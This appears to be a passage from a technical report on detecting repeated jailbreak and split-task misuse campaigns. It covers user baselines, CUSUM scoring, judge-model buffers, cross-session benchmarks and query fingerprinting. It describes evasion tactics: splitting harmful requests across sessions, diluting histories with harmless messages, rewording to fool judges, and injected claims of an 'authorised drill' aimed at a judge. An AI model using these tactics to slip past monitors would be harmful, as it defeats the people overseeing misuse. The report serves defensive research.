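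Baselines built on refusals also miss attackers who are rarely refused. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had AI agents pursue two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit, across nine models. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% over one conversation and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures when the agents split up the work. An attacker who works this way may have fewer refusals on record than an honest security engineer. Isak and Dressman's detector therefore tracks what each user ID has obtained across sessions, though they assumed that the attacker uses only one account.

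### Networks, applications and regions

A source baseline compares current activity from a network, application or region with past activity from the same source. It can reveal a rise spread over many users, none of whom has an unusual total.

Applications are often easier to predict than people, because their instructions and tasks change less. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of the business software company Salesforce described a system built on this idea in a 2026 conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. Salesforce's customers build their own AI agents on its platform, and the company is not allowed to read their prompts. Its detector therefore uses records of what the agents do, such as how often they query a database and whether they open fields for the first time. It compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. Adding the agent's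 baseline to the user's substantially reduced false alarms.

The system raises fewer than 30 alerts from about 1.8 million prompts a day. That is a manageable workload, but it could also mean that the system misses a lot. The speakers were still building the process for recording which alerts were correct. The system also looks for misuse of data access rather than jailbreaks, so the talk is better evidence that baselines at several levels are practical than that they catch jailbreak campaigns.

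For a large source, the variation in the count matters as much as its average. Suppose an application draws 1,000 innocent flags on a typical day. Under the Poisson model the standard deviation is about 32, so 1,100 flags would be very unusual. But if the application's underlying rate varies by about 10% from day to day, the standard deviation is about 105 and 1,100 flags would be ordinary. The operator should measure the variation directly, and compare Mondays with other Mondays if use follows the working week.

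Regional baselines can correct for filters and models that treat languages differently. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, which together accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. A global baseline for refusals would have made Zulu speakers look several times more suspicious than everyone else. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the time overall.

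The normal level of prompt-injection flags for a document or site is usually zero, so a sudden run of flags from a supplier's page deserves inspection even if no employee who opened it has an unusual record. But a security blog that quotes injections as examples will trigger the filter regularly even though it isn't an attack.

WildChat confirms that network addresses identify users poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed during a conversation. Gupta and colleagues grouped addresses in the same state that had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. If one person's flags are spread over four addresses, each address may have very few.

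### New accounts and peer groups

Some security products report no anomalies until a user has built up a history. Skyhigh Security's user baselines need 30 days of activity, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*. For jailbreaks this would be a serious gap, because someone whose account has just been closed can open a new one and get another month without anomaly alerts. The Salesforce speakers instead recommended expecting noisy alerts for about a new agent's first 14 days and warning analysts about them.

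Starting from the population's average avoids the gap, since the formula gives an expected rate from the first message. A peer group can improve that starting point. Suppose that clinicians at hospital customers draw 0.5 flags a week on average and differ less from one another than the general population does. With a gamma shape of 1, the formula for a new clinician becomes

$$\frac{1 + \text{flags so far}}{2 + \text{weeks observed}}.$$

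The probability of two or more flags in the first week is then 11%, compared with 2% under the general formula. After 40 weeks and 20 flags, the two formulas give almost the same rate (0.50 and 0.49), so the choice of group matters mainly at the beginning.

Microsoft's Sentinel, a security monitoring product, already compares each user's activity with their own past activity, that of their peers and that of the whole organisation. It also marks accounts as new for their first 30 days. An example from singhabhi shows how such comparisons might apply to AI traffic, with a user who normally makes ten requests a day making 500 in an hour.

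Comparing users with their peers can also make short-lived changes easier to interpret. A student who usually sends harmless homework questions might send 50 defensive prompts during a weekend hacking competition and, at the rate Campbell and colleagues measured, receive six refusals. This looks like an attack compared with the student's own past, but the other team members will show the same rise.

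Anyone can type that they are a doctor, so the operator should group users by something harder to fake, such as the customer organisation's contract. If software instead groups accounts by similar behaviour, it may put thirty accounts run by one attacker together because they all draw many flags, and each will then look normal for its group. Grouping by industry or type of application is less precise but avoids this problem.

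### When the normal level moves

A user's baseline can shift when the model changes, even if the user's behaviour stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that the chatbot's toxic answers fell sharply after June 2023, and attributed this mainly to an update of OpenAI's model. An operator who counted flagged answers would have seen many users appear to improve at once.

Changing models can have an even larger effect on refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same biology prompts to several models, and refusal rates in its basic version ranged from zero for DeepSeek R1 to 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of even the benign prompts. A biologist who switched between these models would need a new baseline. Applying the same adjustment to every user may not be enough. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused completely different conversations, so a change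 of model could raise one user's refusal rate and lower another's.

Filter changes are easier to measure because the operator can run the old and new versions on the same traffic. When Anthropic's flag rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, the expected number of flags for someone sending 200 queries a week would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.1. Under the Poisson model, the chance of three or more flags in a week is about 4% at the old rate and 0.015% at the new one. An operator still using the old baseline would overlook that three flags had become much stronger evidence. If the flag rate rose instead, the old baseline would produce many false alarms.

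Scoring a fixed sample of messages after every update helps the operator tell whether the filter or users' behaviour has changed. Because the messages stay the same, any difference in their scores must come from the filter. The operator can then rescale old counts, preferably separately for each peer group, or rescore stored messages if it still has their text. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat as a similar fixed sample when they set the thresholds of earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of its conversations.

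Viral jailbreak prompts can change the normal level of flags. Zhao and colleagues found the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak 2,337 times in WildChat, from 531 users, and another called "Narotica" 3,903 times, from 211 users. Users often copied such prompts exactly from online posts. When one spreads, hundreds of curious people may be flagged for the first time in the same week. These are real jailbreak attempts, so the operator shouldn't treat them as harmless, but adding them to everyone's baseline would also raise the limits for unrelated attacks. It is better to count a known viral prompt separately and judge the remaining flags against the usual level.

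### Choosing the reference period

A rolling baseline uses the most recent weeks and discards older ones, so it adapts to new models, new jobs and school terms. A fixed baseline uses a chosen period and stays the same until somebody replaces it. It becomes outdated, but a sustained attack doesn't gradually shift what counts as normal.

Operators can use several periods of past activity at once. Microsoft's Sentinel uses 180 days of history to check whether a user is performing an action for the first time, but only ten days to check whether the action is uncommon for that user, and seven to detect a burst of similar operations. Skyhigh refreshes its thresholds every two months. A fixed schedule is unlikely to be enough for AI systems, because a new model can suddenly change refusal rates. Operators should recalibrate whenever the model or filter changes.

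The main danger of a rolling baseline is that it may include weeks that already contain an attack. For example, an account might draw no flags for ten weeks and then five a week. The formula above gives the first five-flag week a probability of about one in ten million. If nobody acts and the baseline keeps updating, it will rise to 2.4 flags a week after ten of these weeks, and another five-flag week will then have a probability of about 10%.

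Attackers can distort the population's baseline too. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to an attacker who draws 20 flags a week, while everyone else follows the gamma model. The average rises only from 0.1 to 0.12, but the estimated shape falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. An innocent user's estimated chance of getting three or more flags in a week would then be 1.5%, twice the true figure. Removing accounts closed for abuse before estimating reduces the error, as does checking whether a few of the highest counts are driving the result.

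The Salesforce speakers sensibly advised learning normal behaviour before an attack occurs, but the operator of a new service can't know that its first weeks were free of attacks. To limit the effect of attacks on the normal level, the operator can leave the latest two weeks out of the rolling period, so that a new attack doesn't immediately raise the limit meant to detect it. Weeks that set off an alarm should stay out until a reviewer has cleared them. The operator can also compare current activity with an older, fixed period.

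None of these methods fully deals with a patient attacker. The user with 20 flags in 40 weeks may be a clinician or someone who attempts a jailbreak every couple of weeks. With the odds from the report's first example, the attacker would have about a 20% chance of at least one success by the twentieth flag. A baseline that adapted only to each user's history would treat both people alike. Operators can cap how far a user's history may raise their limit, and have a reviewer read a sample of the flagged exchanges before raising it further. For the most dangerous subjects, such as nerve agents, the limit should not rise with the user's history unless the operator has verified a legitimate reason for the work.

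## Adding up weak signals in one user's history

Once an operator has a baseline for a user, it needs a rule for combining the evidence from that user's messages. A few suspicious messages should count for more together than any of them does alone, but heavy use by itself shouldn't make a user look guilty.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose a user sends 100 messages. Three score 0.9 on a filter's scale from 0 to 1, and the other 97 score 0.05. The average is about 0.08, close to that of a user whose messages all score 0.05. An attacker could lower the average further by sending more harmless messages, such as requests for recipes.

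Giving recent messages more weight doesn't solve the problem. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that when every message has the same score, any weighted average equals that score. Twenty messages at 0.5 therefore average the same as one, and a user could keep sending them forever without triggering an alarm set at 0.7. A weighted average also can't exceed the highest score in it, so it never catches anyone a single-event filter with the same threshold would miss.

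Other simple rules fail in the opposite direction, by making innocent users look suspicious. Adding up the raw scores gives this attacker about 7.6, but an innocent user who sends 1,000 messages at 0.05 gets 50. Treating each score as the probability that a message is malicious, and messages as independent, gives a user with 100 messages at 0.05 a 99.4% chance of having sent at least one malicious message.

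Corll's alternative starts from the highest score in a conversation. It adds as much as 0.45, in proportion to the share of the user's turns that match a suspicious pattern, and 0.15 for each additional kind of pattern. It also adds bonuses for scores that keep rising and for several near-identical messages in a row. A conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 therefore gets 0.95 instead of 0.5. In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the innocent conversations.

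The test conditions favoured the formula. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences containing typical injection phrases, which the patterns are designed to match. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attacks use innocuous wording. Most of the innocent conversations came from WildChat, and Corll kept only those with every turn labelled non-toxic, which probably lowered the false-alarm rate.

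The results also depend heavily on numbers set by hand. Raising the maximum addition for matching turns from 0.375 to 0.40 increased the share of attacks caught from 77.4% to 89.8%. With the higher maximum, attacks that matched one weak pattern (worth 0.3) in every turn scored exactly 0.7.

Somewhat like an average, the formula gives a few weak signals little weight when the history is long. Three turns scoring 0.5 among 100 add only 0.45 × 0.03, or about 0.01, to the highest score. The formula therefore suits a conversation of a few turns better than a user's whole record.

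### Weighing each message as evidence

A better method compares how likely each message would be if the user were innocent with how likely it would be if the user were probing the guardrails. Suppose the filter flags 0.05% of messages from innocent users and 30% of messages from users who are probing. The second figure is lower than the 90% in the earlier example because people who probe also send ordinary messages.

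A flag is then 600 times as likely from someone who is probing, and a clean message is about 0.7 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios together for every message gives the weight of the whole history. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{flag: } \ln\frac{0.30}{0.0005} \approx +6.4 \qquad \text{clean message: } \ln\frac{0.70}{0.9995} \approx -0.36$$

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The tester adds up the values as observations arrive and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. The total reaches an upper limit of 13.8 when the history is about a million times as likely to come from a prober as from an innocent user, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

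If one user in a thousand is probing, the odds that this user is an attacker are about a thousand to one, not a million to one, provided the two assumed flag rates are correct.

Wald's test also assumes that a user is either innocent or probing from the first message onwards. But the behaviour on an account can change, for example when somebody steals it. If the operator kept a single running total, 1,000 clean messages would bring it to −356, and a thief could then draw 57 flags in a row without setting off the alarm.

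The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \ell_t).$$

Here $G_t$ is the user's score after message $t$, and $\ell_t$ is that message's value, either +6.4 or −0.36. A long innocent history now leaves the score at zero and builds up no credit. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, though the proof applies only when the assumed rates are right.

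With the alarm set at 13.8, two flags in a row bring the score to 12.8, and a third brings it to 19.2. The third flag still sets off the alarm if there are up to 15 clean messages between the first flag and the third. A user who has 30% of their messages flagged collects three flags in about ten messages on average, so the alarm usually goes off early.

CUSUM therefore works much like the three-flag rule, except that about 18 clean messages cancel each flag. Under CUSUM, the busy application with five scattered flags in 10,000 harmless messages would keep its account, because its score would return to zero long before the next flag.

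### Clustered flags and near misses

If innocent flags arrived independently at a rate of 0.05%, three would fall close enough together to raise a false alarm about once in 59 million messages, or roughly once a week for a service with ten million messages a day. Under the gamma model from the previous section, which allows for differences between users, the same service would have between 30 and 40 false alarms a day.

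Using each user's own expected flag rate reduces false alarms. A security engineer who innocently draws flags on 1% of messages would set off the standard test about once every 8,000 messages. If the operator sets the engineer's expected rate to 1% instead of 0.05%, each flag adds only 3.4 to the score, and it takes five flags close together to set off the alarm.

CUSUM can also overcount clustered flags. If a nurse rephrases a wrongly blocked question twice and draws three flags, CUSUM would count them as three independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same mistake.

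To correct for this, the operator can measure how often one flag follows another. Suppose that after a flag, the next message draws another flag 20% of the time for innocent users and 60% of the time for probers. The second flag is only three times as likely to come from a prober's message as from an innocent user's, so it should add 1.1 instead of 6.4. It would then take eight flags in a row to trigger the alarm. This protects the nurse, but it lets an attacker draw five more flags before anyone steps in.

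The same method can use messages that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose that 0.5% of innocent messages and 10% of probing messages score between 0.70 and 0.79. A probing message is then 20 times as likely as an innocent one to score in this range, so each message that does adds 3.0 to the user's total. In the earlier example, the user with twelve near misses would set off the alarm on the fifth.

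### Sparse probing and longer windows

A test tuned for dense probing can miss someone who spreads out their attempts. If a user is flagged once every 25 messages, the score returns to zero before each new flag. After 1,000 messages, they would have 40 flags, compared with an average of half a flag for an innocent user, but the score would never have exceeded 6.4.

The operator can run a second CUSUM that assumes a prober draws flags on only 2% of messages. Each flag then adds 3.7 and each clean message subtracts about 0.02, so it takes about 187 clean messages to cancel a flag. The two tests catch different patterns:

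| User's history | Highest score, tuned for 30% | Highest score, tuned for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags in a row, then none | 19.2 (alarm) | 11.1 |
| One flag every 25 messages | 6.4 | 16.6 at the fifth flag (alarm) |
| One flag in 1,000 messages | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Running both tests covers both kinds of probing, but each adds its own false alarms. The second test also takes about 100 messages to catch the sparse prober, who may have succeeded by then.

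Counting flags over a fixed window is cruder but easier to explain to a reviewer. An innocent user who draws flags at the average rate has about a 0.02% chance of getting five or more flags in 1,000 messages. The operator can keep separate counts for the last 20, 200 and 1,000 messages so that both short bursts and slow campaigns stand out.

An attacker can dilute a window measured in messages by sending harmless messages, and can outlast a window measured in days by waiting, so it makes sense to use both kinds. Long windows require only the dates and scores of past prompts, not their text.

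### Choosing the alarm level from known attacks

The limit of 13.8 depends on assumed flag rates. An operator with a collection of real or simulated attacks can use those to set the limit instead. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a way to do this for single conversations. The method marks the point at which each attack succeeds, then finds the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of the attacks before that point. To stop at least 90% of future attacks, a threshold chosen from 99 examples has to stop 90 of the 99.

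The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any scoring system, provided that new attacks come from the same mixture as the examples. The guarantee still holds if an attacker adapts from turn to turn within a conversation, but not if attackers switch to new methods after the operator sets the threshold.

The guarantee also covers only missed attacks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an operator could satisfy it by stopping every conversation at the start. How many innocent conversations a threshold interrupts depends on how well the scores separate them from attacks.

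### When the scores have nothing to add up

Two tests of CUSUM published in 2026 had very different results. Yan and colleagues trained a small model that used the internal activity of the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B to estimate how close a conversation was to a harmful answer. On conversations that averaged about five turns, their full system caught 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of innocent conversations. Removing CUSUM raised those figures to 93.8% and 13.8%.

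CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms but missed more attacks. It also delayed the warning, which came an average of 1.11 turns before the harmful answer, compared with 1.49 without it. A false-alarm rate of 7.9% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the test was difficult because it matched each attack with an innocent conversation on the same topic.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) got much worse results in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August audit of several jailbreak defences. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with six models that anyone can download, using attacks that spread a harmful request over several polite turns. Of these, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak.

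The CUSUM monitor caught 306 of the jailbreaks, or 12.1%. It also raised 523 alarms on the other 3,474 conversations, a false-alarm rate of 15.1%. Raising alarms at random in 15% of conversations would have caught more jailbreaks. The alarm rate also didn't track how often each model was jailbroken. Jailbreaks succeeded most often against DeepSeek-r1, in 75.7% of conversations, but the monitor raised alarms in only 12.7%. For Gemma 4, jailbreaks succeeded in 21% of conversations and the monitor raised alarms in 26.8%.

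CUSUM works only if the running total rises on average during an attack and falls during innocent use. At the flag rates used above, each message adds an average of 1.67 to a prober's total and subtracts an average of 0.35 from an innocent user's. In the audit, the individual turns of an attack scored much like ordinary messages, so the total had no upward trend. A lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks, but false alarms would have increased about as quickly.

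The audit is weak evidence against CUSUM itself. Pratap and colleagues chose that rule because the monitoring method they were testing doesn't specify how to combine scores. The paper that introduced the method reported a 93% success rate on a different benchmark. Pratap and colleagues also pooled results from two scorers, one of which only looked for keywords, and counted an alarm as false whenever a conversation did not end in a jailbreak. Some of the 523 may therefore have been failed attacks, which a campaign detector should catch.

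Before relying on a running total, an operator can check for this problem by scoring known attacks and innocent histories and comparing the average change per message. If the averages are similar, changing the threshold won't help, and the operator needs better scores. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring the conversation as a whole, including how far its meaning has drifted and how much sensitive information has accumulated. The problem affects repeated jailbreaks less, because many of the failed attempts are flagged.

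### Keeping the worst messages

A running total reduces each message to a number. Alternatively, a system can keep the text of a user's most suspicious messages and have a language model judge them together. This may reveal that questions which look harmless on their own share one dangerous subject.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this idea with a set of tasks called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on its answer, a safety-trained model refused to answer it and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

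The attackers tried to get answers with jailbreaks or by splitting a question into innocent-looking parts. Against GPT-5, the best splitting method produced correct answers to 50.6% of the biology questions, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. A defence that recognises only jailbreaks would therefore miss the more effective attack.

The researchers first tested how well a filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, could recognise harmful prompts one at a time. Meta built this small model for moderating conversations. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

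| Filter judging single prompts | AUC for jailbreaks | AUC for split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of the same attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The filter recognised jailbreaks more easily, even though the test made harmful and innocent examples unusually hard to tell apart. The innocent examples were also jailbreak prompts or parts of split questions, but they came from questions that models willingly answer, so the filter had to recognise a dangerous subject inside a jailbreak. For campaign detection, the use of a jailbreak is itself a warning sign, whatever the subject.

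Brown and colleagues then moved from single prompts to users. Their first defence was a rolling window, in which a judge model reads a user's most recent messages. They assumed the window could hold about 30 messages. This defence worked well when half the messages were harmful, but it failed when the attacker sent enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out of the window.

In their second defence, the trained filter scores each of a user's messages, and the system stores the 30 with the highest scores in a buffer. The judge reads these from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is misusing the service. A harmless message can displace a harmful one only by getting a higher score.

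The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 messages. With the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge, the buffer raised the AUC for split tasks from 0.76 to 0.79. With the much larger Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding a pattern across thirty. Both judges date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

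These gains shouldn't be quoted as results for repeated jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the researchers published curves showing the trade-off between missed attackers and mistaken flags, and the buffer outperformed single-prompt detection there too.

An AUC of 0.86 is far too low for closing accounts automatically. In one test on split tasks, one in 100 of an attacker's messages was harmful, and the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. Only 13% of the buffer's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for single prompts. When one message in ten was harmful, the figures were closer, at 18.7% and 15.6%. The buffer therefore helps most when an attacker hides a few harmful messages among many harmless ones.

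A long history can make an innocent user's buffer look worse. A thirty-message buffer holds the most suspicious 7.5% of a 400-message history, but only the top 0.75% of a 4,000-message one. Somebody who has written crime fiction for years could fill it with murder scenes. The judge should therefore know how many messages the thirty were chosen from and when the user sent each one, and the operator should let old entries expire.

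Choosing messages by a single score can also lose relevant evidence. Isak and Dressman found that this could happen when noisy content misled defences that compress a user's history along one dimension. An operator could reserve some places in the buffer for each dangerous subject, so that a burst of hacking questions would not push out two about nerve agents. Near-copies of a message can also crowd out other evidence, so it is better to store one copy with a count.

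### Reading the whole log or a selection

Current models can read far more than thirty messages, so an operator might give the judge a user's entire history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) compared this approach with a selective memory. It introduced the Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark, which has two versions, or splits, of 54 scenarios each. In each split, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions with an AI agent, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

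The attacks include slow prompt injections and data theft in small steps, so the benchmark is more relevant to split attacks than to repeated jailbreaks. Azarafrooz used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for the attacks in three ways: judging each session alone, reading the whole log at once, or reading a memory of up to 50 items chosen mainly for how surprising they were.

For the harder split, Azarafrooz had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged. The new versions looked like authorised work but kept concrete details such as file names and web addresses. The innocent scenarios stayed the same.

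| What the model read | Attacks caught, first split | Attacks caught, harder split | False alarms on 14 attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| A 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The per-session judge and the whole-log reader each missed nearly half of the attacks they had caught before. The 50-item memory missed about a quarter of those it had caught and raised the fewest false alarms. On the 14 ordinary scenarios, the per-session judge raised three false alarms and the other two raised none.

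The whole-log reader seems to have overlooked suspicious messages among the ordinary ones, even though the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. On the harder split, it missed six attacks that the per-session judge caught, but caught five that the judge missed. Together, the three methods caught 21 of the 26 attacks, so combining them may be worthwhile.

These results are preliminary. The study comes from a company, Intrinsec AI, and Azarafrooz acknowledges that it used synthetic data, first-draft instructions and models from only one family. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals for detection rates on the harder split are wide, at about 54% to 86% for the memory and about 32% to 68% for the whole-log reader. The rewording was designed to fool the per-session judge, not the memory, so an attacker who targeted the memory might reduce its lead.

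A judge that reads users' messages can itself become a target of prompt injection. In some of the benchmark's scenarios, the user claims in a final session that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill and asks the judge to withdraw the alert. The benchmark counts a withdrawal as a missed attack. This is sensible because the judge can't verify a claim that arrives through the same channel as the attack. An operator should confirm such claims through the customer's administrator or contract.

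Running a judge after every message would be expensive. If the judge reads a user's worst messages only after a new flag, a service with ten million messages a day and a flag rate of 0.05% needs about 5,000 calls a day. That works for repeated jailbreaks, but people who split up a harmful task may never be flagged. To catch them, the operator would also have to check histories on a schedule, such as after every hundredth message from each user, which would require up to 100,000 more calls a day.

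## Recognising variations of the same attempt

A running total can show that a user keeps sending suspicious messages, but the operator has to compare the text of those messages to learn whether they are versions of one another. A reusable jailbreak usually consists of a template, such as a role-play scene or a set of invented rules, and a prohibited question that the user inserts into it. Two messages may share the template, the question or both.

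### Comparing the words

The comparison that needs the least computation uses an ordinary hash, which lets the operator check a new message against millions of old ones in a single lookup. It finds only exact repeats, but these are common among viral jailbreaks. The operator can catch more of them by first converting the text to lower case and removing extra spaces and invisible characters. A copied template with a new question at the end will still not match.

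A small change to a request leaves many of its word sequences intact. The request "tell me how to pick the lock on a shed door" has eleven words, which form nine overlapping three-word sequences. If the user replaces "shed" with "garage", seven of the nine stay the same. Together the two versions contain eleven distinct sequences, so their overlap is 7/11, or 64%. The paraphrase "What's the way into a locked outbuilding without its key" shares no sequence with either version, though it asks for much the same thing.

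A fuzzy hash condenses these sequences into a fingerprint. The computer scientist Andrei Broder developed one such method, MinHash, in the 1990s to find near-copies of web pages. A program hashes every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their overlap. If the program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, the two lock requests should agree on about 64 values.

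The operator doesn't have to compare every pair of fingerprints in full. It can divide the 100 values into 20 groups of five and compare two messages only if they agree on a whole group. For messages with overlap $s$, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^5)^{20},$$

or about 89% for the two lock requests and 0.6% for two texts that overlap by 20%.

Comparing word sequences works much better for finding a reused template than a reused question. If each message is a 400-word template followed by a 15-word question, two messages with the same template and different questions overlap by about 93%, while two with the same question in unrelated templates overlap by less than 2%. Innocent templates also produce high overlaps, as when a homework app puts the same 400 words of instructions before every pupil's question. Removing each application's fixed instructions before computing the fingerprint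 avoids most of these false matches.

### Comparing the meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A good embedding model would give the outbuilding question, and perhaps a French translation too, an embedding close to that of the shed request.

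Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, matched prompts in a similar way, using the numbers a language model computes internally at the end of a prompt. Their system compares these with stored examples of attacks and innocent prompts, and labels the new prompt as whichever it resembles more. Two AI agents then check the label by simulating and reviewing a response, and the system adds the result to its memory. The paper reports an accuracy of 98% in one place and an average of 85% in another. Even 98% would be too low for ordinary traffic if many of the errors were innocent prompts labelled as attacks.

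Embeddings take more computation and storage than fuzzy hashes. An embedding of 1,000 numbers at four bytes each takes up four kilobytes, so a service with ten million daily messages would add 40 gigabytes a day. Embeddings also reveal more about what a user wrote.

The main difficulty is that prompts can have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even when they aren't variations of the same attempt. If a nurse and a poisoner ask about the same lethal dose, their questions will have similar embeddings. In a long jailbreak, the template may also affect the embedding more than the question does, so that role-play prompts look alike whether the characters discuss nerve agents or a wedding.

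### Separating the question from its wrapping

Before comparing jailbreaks, the operator can use a language model to separate the question in each one from the template around it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a few worked examples and asked it to return the question and the template, with a placeholder where the question had been. It did this correctly 95% of the time. If a message is encoded or in another language, the operator can decode or translate it first.

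The operator can then store one fingerprint for the template and another for the question. The template fingerprint links hundreds of people who copied the same forum post. The question fingerprint, preferably an embedding, links forty differently worded questions about one toxin, whatever story surrounds each one.

Like the judge in the previous section, this method needs a model call for each message, so it is affordable for flagged messages but expensive for all traffic. It works poorly when part of a prompt is nonsense, as in some machine-generated attacks. It can also remove the context that shows a message is harmless. A crime novelist's scene and a real poisoner's request may both reduce to one sentence about an undetectable poison, so a reviewer should see the original messages as well as the stripped versions.

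### From image classifiers to shared fingerprints

Spam filters and plagiarism checkers already used text fingerprints when *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed comparing the queries that people send to an AI model. The aim was to stop attackers from creating adversarial examples, which are images with changes that make a classifier mislabel them but make no important difference to a person. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals can find one by submitting thousands of slightly different images and watching how the answers change. These images are unusually similar to one another, so comparing them can reveal the attack even though each may look harmless.

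Their detector kept a history for each account. It converted every image into a list of 256 numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it. It flagged a new query if the average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history fell below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order.

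Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed about 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections on average, while the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, close to the highest rate possible for a method that needs 50 neighbours. If the operator closed the account at each detection, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts. When the researchers disguised the first attack's queries, it still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

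An attacker with enough accounts could still complete the attack. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker switched accounts after each detection, and the earlier defence answered 322 of 328 attack queries. The Blacklight system compares every query with all recent ones, regardless of who sent them.

Blacklight first rounds an image's pixel values to remove tiny changes. It then hashes every run of 20 neighbouring pixels (50 for large images), mixing in a secret value so that attackers can't predict the hashes. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint, and rejects a query that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier query.

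The researchers tested eight attacks on four image-recognition tasks. For seven of the attacks, Blacklight made its first detection after an average of two to eight queries and detected more than 96% of all queries. For the eighth, the first detection took up to 42 queries on average, and on three of the tasks Blacklight detected only about 64% of the attack's queries. When detected queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

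Sharing one history among all users makes speed important. With a million stored queries, Blacklight needed four to eight milliseconds to check a small image, whereas Chen and colleagues' method would have taken 12 seconds. Blacklight's fingerprints took up about two gigabytes.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted their queries to the defence could overcome Blacklight and similar systems.

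### Why similarity causes false alarms

Every system of this kind needs a limit, $\tau$, on how far apart two queries can be and still count as a match. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed what happens when the operator changes it. In simplified form, the two rates are

$$\text{false alarms} = P(\text{distance between two innocent queries} \le \tau),$$

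$$\text{detection} = P(\text{distance between an attack query and its variation} \le \tau).$$

Raising the distance threshold $\tau$ catches more of the attacker's variations but also flags more innocent queries. This trade-off is mild when innocent queries are far apart and the attacker's variations are close together. Hooda and colleagues confirmed on samples of up to a million images that it gets worse as the variations spread out.

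Innocent images can be similar enough to trigger false alarms. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied photographs and 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found a rate of 25.5% on successive film frames showing people's heads.

Their alternative subtracts each query from the next, then measures the angle between successive changes. An automated search changes its queries according to a rule, so the angles cluster around a few values, while those for unrelated images vary widely. This method reduced false alarms on the film frames to 18.0%, which is still far too high for a video service. Mixing in enough innocent queries also weakened it, until the researchers added a first stage to remove queries unlike the others.

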